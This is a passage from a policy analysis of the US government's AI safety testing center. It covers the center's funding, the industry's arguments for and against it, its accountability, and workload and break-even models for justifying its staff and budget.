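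Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to prove that a model is dangerous, whereas a drug company has to prove that its drug is safe. This makes it harder to block a model for bad reasons, which matters to a company that had recently lost the use of two models for part of a month. But the government could never win a case without skilled testers who had studied the model beforehand. If Congress passed such a bill and left the center's funding at $10 million, the government could hardly use its new power.

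The lack of licensing is a weakness because, if developers could choose any evaluator, evaluators would have a reason to be lenient, as bank supervisors did when they depended on fees from the banks they examined.

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for an independent industry standards body for the most advanced AI, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organization that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers, charges them fees and answers to the SEC. Sizov remarks that Hassabis was describing the job the government had created CAISI to do. A body like FINRA could pay experts more than the civil service does, and Congress couldn't cut its budget. But FINRA has thousands of member firms, and only a few companies develop advanced AI. If five of them shared the cost equally, each would provide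 20 percent of the new body's income, a larger share than Washington Mutual provided to its lenient supervisor. The proposal could work if membership were compulsory and a government agency could overrule the body, as the SEC can overrule FINRA.

Some investors are much more hostile to regulation. In a 2023 manifesto, Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in many AI companies, listed "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the enemies of progress. In August 2025 his firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political committee that began with more than $100 million. The committee mainly opposes state AI laws and wants a single national framework, so its stated aims don't require closing a federal testing body. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports candidates who favor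 AI safeguards.

Big technology companies also fund Chamber of Progress, which asked the incoming Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). The industry is divided over how much regulation there should be. Its public statements show far more support for a federal testing body than opposition to one, though a testing body is easier to support when it has no power to block anything.

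### Would the cost and delay arguments work?

The cost argument hardly applies to the center, which has a budget of about $10 million and charges companies nothing. Reactor owners would pay lower fees if the NRC shrank, but AI developers would save nothing if Congress closed the center. However, Congress closed OTA even though its budget was also small.

The administration's request would give the center $17 million more while cutting NIST's laboratories as a whole. Opposition could also come from scientists who lose funding for work on measurement or materials, and from companies that use their results. They could reasonably ask whether the center deserves the money more.

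American developers cannot yet complain that testing delays them, because they can release a model before the center has finished testing it, or without offering it for testing at all. If testing became compulsory, delay could become expensive. Suppose a model earns most of its money in the six months before a better one replaces it. A four-week test that holds up the launch would take away about 15 percent of that period. The company may lose no time if the testers work alongside its own safety team before launch.

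The June directive against Anthropic gives companies a reason to want more government testers, because the government showed that it could take models off the market without relying on its testing body. A developer accused of releasing a dangerous model would be better off if the government had experts who could examine it quickly. Drug companies also came to want more FDA reviewers, but only after years in which the agency could keep their products off the market.

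### Remit and accountability

The remit argument is weak against voluntary testing, because a company would struggle to sue over tests it can decline. But if the center tried to require testing under NIST's existing authority over measurement and standards, it would probably lose in court. NIST and its predecessor have worked mainly through voluntary standards for more than a century, and a judge would see compulsory testing of AI models as a major question that Congress had not clearly answered.

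Obernolte's bill would give the center a legal basis, making it harder for an administration to close. If Congress describes the center's work only as voluntary, companies could later cite that as evidence that Congress had considered and rejected compulsory testing, much as tobacco companies cited the cigarette laws it had passed. The center would be much safer with an express power to demand access than with a general phrase about promoting AI security.

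A government can also narrow an institute's scope by announcement, without a lawsuit, as Britain and the United States did in 2025. A narrower institute may do better work, and one that avoids politically contested subjects such as bias in chatbots may last longer. But narrowing may leave nobody in government covering the subjects it drops.

Unlike the CFPB, CAISI has no independent income and depends on Congress to fund it each year. Its director has no fixed term, and no law stops the president from giving its staff orders. A company would therefore have very little basis for complaining that the center is unaccountable.

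Critics of the administration have a better version of the complaint, which is that the White House controls the center informally, so Congress can't easily find out who decided to stop the reports. Even a law giving the director a fixed term might not help after *Trump v. Slaughter*. Instead of trying to make the center independent, Congress could require it to publish its findings by a set date or to send them to congressional committees at the same time as the White House, which would be easier to enforce.

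### Bias and duplication

Of the arguments industries use against regulators, the claim that findings are biased or unnecessary applies best to an AI safety institute. It can also do the most damage, because an institute without legal powers depends entirely on other people believing its results.

Testers make choices that a critic can fairly question. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous hacking task in 2 percent of attempts. It has about a 10 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, and about a 64 percent chance in 50. A company could call the 50-attempt test alarmist because few criminals would try that many times, while a safety researcher could call the five-attempt test complacent because a criminal can run the model as often as he can afford. A report therefore has to give the number of attempts and the reason for choosing it.

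The center's stated purpose adds to the problem. NIST told its advisers that it would use the new money partly to promote America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", and also to analyze Chinese models. In September 2025 the center published an unfavorable assessment of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which anyone can download and test. The findings may have been right, but foreign governments have an obvious reason to discount them, because the center also promotes DeepSeek's American rivals. Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission over a similar conflict between promotion and safety.

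The best defense against a charge of bias is to publish the methods and let others repeat the test. The center gave up that defense when it stopped publishing, so neither it nor its critics can show whether its unpublished reports treat companies equally. The British institute is in a stronger position because outside researchers can criticize its published work. Joint testing by the two would also help, since an error or a political preference is less likely to affect both.

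Companies could also argue that others already do the center's job. Developers test their own models before release, and independent groups such as METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, also evaluate them. This argument is stronger than it was against OTA, because some of these groups have considerable skill and sometimes get early access. But the independent groups also depend on the companies' consent, and developers have a stake in how their own tests turn out. A government tester can use classified knowledge about weapons that no private group may see. The center is therefore easier to justify for testing biological, chemical and nuclear risks than for general measures of ability, which many others publish.

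### Extra work without lawsuits

Most of the procedures that slow the SEC don't apply to an institute that writes no binding rules. It does not have to answer thousands of comments, and a judge will not strike down a test report for weak cost-benefit analysis. Opponents still have milder tools. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request the institute's records, and staff must check each record for trade secrets before releasing it. The Information Quality Act of 2000 lets affected companies ask an agency to correct information it has published. A company with a good objection is right to file such a request, but a small staff would struggle to handle a long series of them.

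So far, supporters have threatened to add more work than opponents have. The House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* lists the ten bills that the committee passed, including the center's. At least five of the others would give NIST new duties:

- guidelines for making federal data easier to use in training AI
- resources for documenting AI models
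- standards for tracing the origin of digital content
- a program to track flaws in AI systems
- better measurement of data centers' energy and water use

These are reasonable things for NIST to do, but the center will probably have to help with several of them. Obernolte himself said the center would have too many responsibilities for $20 million a year.

Developers can also add to the pressure unintentionally by giving access late. If a full evaluation takes six weeks and a company hands over its model two weeks before launch, the staff can finish only a third of it by then. A critic could cite the thin published result as evidence that the center adds little.

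### Access, experts and state laws

The main way to weaken an institute that relies on voluntary access to models is to stop cooperating with it. A developer that disliked a report could give the testers less time the next year, or withhold the version of its model without safeguards, which testers use to see what someone determined to misuse the model might get out of it. The developer wouldn't have to file anything or persuade a legislator, so the public might never learn what it had done. Staff who know this may soften a report without anyone asking them to. A bank supervisor who could lose a large bank's fees has a similar incentive, except that the institute would lose information instead of money.

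The threat to withdraw from testing has limits. The few leading companies watch one another, and one that refused testing while its competitors accepted it would look as if it had something to hide. Governments also buy AI systems and could require testing before a purchase. Neither limit would work if all the companies withdrew together, or if the institute had published so little that nobody noticed the withdrawal.

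Institutes also compete for staff with the companies they test. The NRC has long lost people to utilities that pay more, but reactor engineers have many possible employers. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, and most of the people who understand those models have worked for one of these companies or might like to. The reported reason for Burns's removal suggests that a government can't treat every such person as compromised without excluding much of the field. Hiring them, publishing their financial interests and keeping them away from their former employer's models for a time is more practical. During that time, however, an institute that tests five developers can't use the expert on one of them.

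A company that hires an institute's best tester usually just wants a good employee, so departures alone are poor evidence of a campaign to weaken the institute. They still reduce its capacity, and the House bill's cap on expert hires would make them harder to absorb if it proved too low.

Large developers' strongest reason to support a federal institute is that they would rather deal with it than with many states. California passed a law in 2025 requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York passed a similar one. A company that faced 50 versions of such a law would spend a lot of effort on differences that made nobody safer. Reactor companies that fear state regulators will replace the NRC have the same reasonable complaint.

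Congress has already considered this exchange. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft by Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, places the center under a heading on the governance of advanced AI. According to Roll Call, the draft would combine a permanent center with provisions on the safety of advanced models and would override many state AI laws. Companies would get a single set of rules, and the center would get a legal basis.

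Whether that is a good exchange depends on what the federal side can do. If Congress overrode the states' safety laws and left only a voluntary tester with $20 million a year, developers would face fewer binding duties than they do now, even though the center had grown. Critics make the same objection to the crypto industry's preference for the CFTC, which would move oversight to a small agency. If the federal law contained enforceable duties and paid for the staff to check compliance, one competent tester would probably do better than 50 states trying to hire from the same small group of experts.

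A company's general support for the center is therefore less revealing than whether it would back more money and compulsory access without relief from state laws. If it would, it probably wants the testing. If it supports the center only as a reason to remove state laws, it mainly wants the relief and may lose interest in the center's budget after getting it.

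## How an AI safety institute can justify its staff and budget

When Obernolte withdrew his $100 million amendment in June, he conceded that nobody could say how much the American center needed. An institute can answer that question with a workload model, by listing its work, estimating the hours each job takes and dividing the total by the hours one person can work.

### A workload model

The figures here are assumptions chosen for illustration, not measurements from any institute. Suppose an institute evaluates 20 models a year and each evaluation takes 3,000 hours of skilled work, or 60,000 hours in all. After leave, training and meetings, one person has about 1,500 hours a year for evaluations, so the institute needs 40 people. Another 16 people develop new tests, which makes 56. If a fifth of all posts are vacant at any time, the institute needs 70 posts to keep 56 of them filled. In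 general:

posts = (evaluations × hours per evaluation ÷ hours per person + research staff) ÷ (1 − vacancy rate)

At $300,000 a post, including pay, benefits and office costs, 70 posts come to $21 million before any spending on computing.

A budget examiner would notice that the 14 vacant posts draw no salary, so the expected staff bill is only $16.8 million. The institute has to explain what it would do with the other $4.2 million, such as hiring contractors to cover the gaps. GAO's *Human Capital* (2003) describes how the agency that insures American private pensions, whose workload could rise or fall sharply, planned for a mix of federal staff and contractors. An AI safety institute doesn't control how many models companies release, so it has the same reason to keep some capacity flexible.

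| Change to one assumption | Posts needed | Cost before computing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | $21.0 million |
| 30 evaluations a year instead of 20 | 95 | $28.5 million |
| 2,000 hours per evaluation instead of 3,000 | 54 | $16.2 million |
| 1,200 working hours per person instead of 1,500 | 83 | $24.9 million |
| No research on new tests | 50 | $15.0 million |
| 10% of posts vacant instead of 20% | 63 | $18.9 million |
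| 45% of posts vacant | 102 | $30.6 million |
| $400,000 a post instead of $300,000 | 70 | $28.0 million |

GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) reports that the vacancy rate at the Energy Department's cleanup office rose from 17 percent in 2024 to 45 percent at the end of fiscal 2025. An institute that can't fill 70 posts should ask for the power to pay more or hire faster, rather than for 102 posts.

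The hours per evaluation are probably the hardest figure to defend. AI tools may cut them, and Graham reports that the NRC's chief data officer says such tools have shortened reactor reviews. But more capable models may need longer tests, because a model that can work on a task for days takes days to test. An examiner should also ask whether the institute has counted test-building twice, once in the 3,000 hours and again in the 16 research posts.

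New recruits take time to become fully productive, and the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending auditor, asks leaders to allow enough time for this in *Government workforce planning* (2026), a report on lessons from its past work. If 20 of the institute's 56 people are new and work at half speed in their first year, the institute loses the work of ten people and would need 83 posts to make that up.

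In a separate audit framework, also published in July 2026, the National Audit Office suggests a high and a low scenario, each changing several assumptions at once. For example, a low case of 15 evaluations at 2,000 hours each, with 10 percent of posts vacant, would need 40 posts and $12 million. A high case of 30 evaluations at 4,000 hours each, with 30 percent vacant, would need 138 posts and about $41 million. A legislator may find that range too wide to be useful, but the institute can narrow it with little effort by recording the actual hours of its next few evaluations.

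### What each sum would buy

The same formula also runs backwards, from a budget to the work it pays for.

| Sum debated in 2026 | Posts at $300,000 | Evaluations a year |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million (current ceiling) | 33 | 5 |
| $20 million (House committee bill) | 66 | 18 |
| $28 million (administration's request) | 93 | 29 |
| $100 million (withdrawn amendment) | 333 | 125 |

On these assumptions, doubling the budget from $10 million to $20 million more than triples the number of evaluations, because the 16 researchers cost the same either way. The $100 million would pay for 125 evaluations, which is probably more than the number of models that warrant a full evaluation, though an institute could spend the money on deeper tests instead. These figures are more useful to an appropriator than a claim that the institute is underfunded, especially if the director also says which models would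 go untested at $10 million.

Legislators who want a smaller institute will say that it could do the same work with fewer people. At the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works hearing in May 2026, one senator said in a statement that the NRC had renewed a reactor license in nearly half the time and cost that were normal two years earlier, and predicted more licensing work with fewer staff. An institute can answer that argument only if it knows how its hours per evaluation have changed. If critics compare its staffing with the British institute's, the counts for both need to include contractors and outside research bodies, which the 1998 comparison of the NRC with its French and Japanese counterparts left out.

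### What auditors look for

The NRC, for example, lost staff while it was unable to show how many people it needed or which ones. GAO reported in September 2026 that the agency was still building a tool to identify its current workforce and project its critical staffing needs. The NRC had delayed the tool several times and now plans to finish it by the end of December 2026. Officials said they hadn't used all the hiring and pay powers that Congress granted in 2024 because they still needed to evaluate the workforce and because the agency had recently reorganized.

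The NRC had spent $335,000 on performance bonuses for 18 people, an average of about $18,600 each. It had no measures of whether bonuses or the other powers helped it hire and keep staff. An earlier GAO report had asked for measures of its recruitment and retention incentives, and the NRC answered in April 2025 that it was developing a new planning process. GAO reported this summer that the NRC had carried out none of the nine recommendations, on various subjects, that GAO had marked as priorities in May 2025.

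A finished planning tool would not have stopped NRC staff from retiring, and a hiring freeze limited what managers could do. NRC officials and most of the outsiders GAO interviewed were also unsure that the new powers would be enough. But an agency that has barely used its existing powers will struggle to persuade Congress to grant more.

An institute with 70 posts could answer most of the questions in the National Audit Office's framework with a spreadsheet of its people, their skills and the skills it lacks. The office accepts that some of the framework's requirements may be out of proportion for small organizations. It wants a source for every important assumption, a test of which assumptions change the answer most, and a check by someone who didn't build the model. The Cabinet Office, which oversees the British civil service, suggests reviewing long-term workforce plans at least twice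 a year.

GAO's 2003 guidance adds that agencies should judge their planning by whether it helps them meet their goals, not by the type of process they use. It describes how the National Human Genome Research Institute sets new goals every five years and asks outside experts which skills it will need to reach them. An AI safety institute would have to ask more often, since the skills it needs change faster.

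Legislators may ask for more detail than auditors do and allow less time to reply. A letter to the NRC's chairman dated September 18, 2026, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), gives the agency 15 days to report the staff hours and cost of each of 27 rulemakings, broken down by office, and how much of each cost it recovers through fees. An agency that hasn't recorded its hours by project can't produce those figures in that time, and a rushed estimate could embarrass it later.

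### The break-even calculation

A workload model shows what work a budget would fund, but not whether that work is worth the money. Nobody can count the disasters an institute has prevented. The Department of Homeland Security has the same difficulty with counterterrorism rules, so it often uses a break-even calculation of how much good a rule must do to justify its cost.

Suppose the danger is an AI-assisted cyberattack that would cost $50 billion. That is about five times the White House's estimate of the damage from NotPetya, a 2017 attack that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. An institute that costs $20 million a year repays its budget if it lowers the yearly chance of such a loss by 0.04 percentage points ($20 million ÷ $50 billion), for example from 1 percent to 0.96 percent.

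That sounds easy, but how easy it is depends on how likely the loss was to begin with.

| Yearly chance of the loss without an institute | Share of such losses the institute must prevent |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2% |
| 1% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 40% |
| 0.04% | 100% |

If the annual chance is below 0.04 percent, the institute can't repay its cost by preventing this kind of loss alone. A legislator who puts the chance at one in 1,000 a year and doubts that testers could stop two attacks in five has a coherent reason to vote no. The calculation shows what someone has to believe to support the institute, not whether the institute works. Those beliefs are easier to argue about than whether safety is worth $20 million.

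An opponent would add the cost of delay. Suppose testing delays each of the 20 models by one week, and each week costs the developer and its customers $5 million. The delays cost $100 million, five times the institute's budget, and raise the break-even point to 0.24 percentage points. If the chance of the loss was 1 percent, the institute has to prevent 24 percent of such losses. With two-week delays, it has to prevent 44 percent.

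The cost of delay is the best argument against compulsory testing, but opponents can easily exaggerate it. A week's delay really costs only what the new model would have added that week to the one customers already have, and some of the money a developer loses goes to its competitors. Testing before launch would also shorten the delay.

Testing could also cause harms that aren't counted in the budget or the delay. A false alarm could keep a useful model off the market, and a company might drop a safeguard it needed after receiving a clean report. Supporters can also add benefits, because the calculation counts only one kind of loss and leaves out deaths and smaller attacks.

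Congress is deciding whether to spend the extra $10 million in the House bill. To be worth its cost, that increase has to lower the chance of the loss by a further 0.02 percentage points. If the institute already tests the most worrying models, each additional evaluation will probably do less good than the ones before it. An institute that argues only for the full $20 million will look evasive when someone asks about the increase.

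Some of these inputs will always be guesses, but evidence could improve most of them. Insurers' records of past attacks can help estimate the size of a loss, and reports of attacks that nearly succeeded, which are far more common than disasters, can help estimate its likelihood. A log of when the institute received each model, when it reported its findings and when the company launched the model would settle most of the argument about delay. Evidence of the institute's own contribution has to come from its findings.

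### Records worth keeping

The institute should record how long each evaluation took and which planned tests it didn't finish. The times alone could mislead, as they do for the NRC's narrower license renewals.

An institute can report how many defects its testers found, but it should count only those that the developer confirmed and fixed before release as a result. A falling count could mean that models are safer or that the tests are worse. The institute can tell which by having someone plant known flaws in a model and seeing how many its testers find.

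The institute should also compare its list of flaws with the developer's, which would answer the complaint that it duplicates the developer's testing. Suppose the institute finds 20 flaws in a model, the developer finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The institute has found eight that the developer missed. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of the total. The developer found 12 of the institute's 20 flaws, or 60 percent. If it found 60 percent of all the flaws, the model has 50, including 12 that neither team found. That estimate is probably too low, because both teams tend to find the easy ones.

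The institute should count how many outside attempts to repeat its published tests succeeded and how many failed, because a record with no failures would suggest that few people had tried.

To document staff lost to industry, an institute should record where people went, how long their posts stayed empty and why candidates turned down offers. The National Audit Office's framework suggests tracking departures of high performers and highly skilled staff separately from others. The NRC's inspector general once found that the agency was good at keeping people with critical skills, but that its slow hiring lengthened vacancies and risked losing applicants, according to FEDweek's *NRC Policies Aid Retention, but Long Process Hampers Recruitment, Says Report*.

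The institute can also use these staffing records to replace the assumed 20 percent vacancy rate with one it can defend. If staff stay four years on average and each takes a year to replace, posts are empty one year in five. If the institute cuts the replacement time to six months, the vacancy rate falls to 11 percent. It then needs 63 posts instead of 70, which saves $2.1 million a year at $300,000 a post.

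### Results an institute can show

Britain's AI Security Institute has the best public record of this kind. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026) reported how three OpenAI models did on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The network's builders had reviewed its security and had not deliberately planted any way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute also said that the network had no active defenders and that a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. It said it had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the public versions.

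Those admissions give opponents something to criticize, but they also make the finding harder to dismiss as biased, because critics can see the test's weaknesses and judge how much they matter. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) covered the result for security professionals the next day. If the American center had published a finding like this one, Congress could have asked the center about it.

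Zero Energy is also the best argument for the 16 research posts. It was the institute's hardest test, and two models beat it on the first attempt, so the institute can no longer use it to tell whether the next model is more capable than they are. The median running cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was only $168, so the main expense in a test like this is probably the people who design it. If a director cuts research to protect the number of evaluations, the institute will soon be running tests that every new model passes.

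The AI Security Institute also found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, had cyber abilities similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Officials can use the gap to estimate how long they have to fix software before anyone can download a model with a given hacking skill. The journal Science published the institute's study of how AI models persuade people, so the institute can cite outside review as well as its own account. These results don't prove that the institute prevented an attack, but they show that it produces information governments would otherwise have to take from companies.

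### Arrangements that protect a budget

Good records help an institute only if somebody is willing to look at them. Several legal and financial arrangements can make the institute harder to cut, though there is a way around each of them.

| Arrangement | Main weakness | What happened under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-year or standing money | Leaders can decline to request or spend it | The CFPB's funding survived the payday lenders' lawsuit, but its own acting director then tried to cut it off |
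| Fees with a minimum for public funding | The institute depends on the companies it tests | The FDA kept its review money in 2025 and still lost staff |
| Flexible pay and hiring | Managers may not use it | The NRC used it for 18 bonuses in two years |
| A legal duty to publish | Officials can delay a report or remove its authors | The US climate assessment came out in 2018, but the government dismissed the next edition's authors in 2025 |
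| Several agencies that use the work | Users may have no say in the decision | The health research agency survived in 1995, but the EPA ended IRIS in 2026 |

Fees don't guarantee a regulator a large staff even when they cover almost all of its budget, as they do at the NRC. The White House's fiscal 2027 proposal would cut the agency's funding by 8.1 percent and its workforce by 196 full-time employees, according to FedScoop. The cut to the NRC's inspector general, who checks the agency's work, would be 24.2 percent.

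In-kind support from AI developers has a similar weakness to fees. Under a British plan announced in October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for a new biosecurity laboratory (EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026)). This is evidence that developers will contribute to public safety work, but the laboratory would struggle if either company withdrew. An institute that evaluates these companies' models should be more cautious about such gifts than a biology laboratory should.

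Exemptions from staff cuts don't reliably keep agencies staffed. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear weapons, had its largest workload since the Cold War, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration*. It was exempt from the federal hiring freeze, but it hired only 35 people while 256 left (Bureaucracy Times' *The National Security Exemption Was Good for Thirty-Five Hires* (2026)). Staff in its most critical occupations fell by 13.6 percent. An exemption allows managers to hire, but it doesn't require them to or persuade anyone to take the job. An AI safety institute that describes its work as national security should not assume that this will keep its posts filled.

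A duty to publish has worked better, at least for a time. A 1990 law requires the American government to produce a national climate assessment at least every four years. The first Trump administration released one in November 2018, although the president said he didn't believe its economic findings. In April 2025, the second Trump administration dismissed nearly 400 people who were working on the next one. The duty protected a finished report better than an unfinished one, which is a reason to require an AI safety institute to publish often and in small pieces.

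Britain protects its auditors differently. Gareth Davies, who heads the National Audit Office, told a committee of the UK Parliament that a cross-party group of members approves his office's budget each year, so the government can't determine its resources. He called this a privileged position. The arrangement suits an auditor that works for Parliament, but it would be harder to set up for an institute inside a government department, and the members could still vote for a cut. Congress could copy part of the idea by having the American center send its budget estimate to the appropriations committees and the White House at the same time, so that members of Congress could see what officials had removed.

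These protections would be easiest to add to Obernolte's bill now. The National Audit Office's *When regulation affects everything from education to transport* advises settling a regulator's funding and accountability at the design stage, because changing them later can be costly if it takes a new law. Congress could also make the bill's optional study of the center's needs compulsory and require it to include a workload model with published assumptions, so that both sides could at least check the figures in the next budget dispute.
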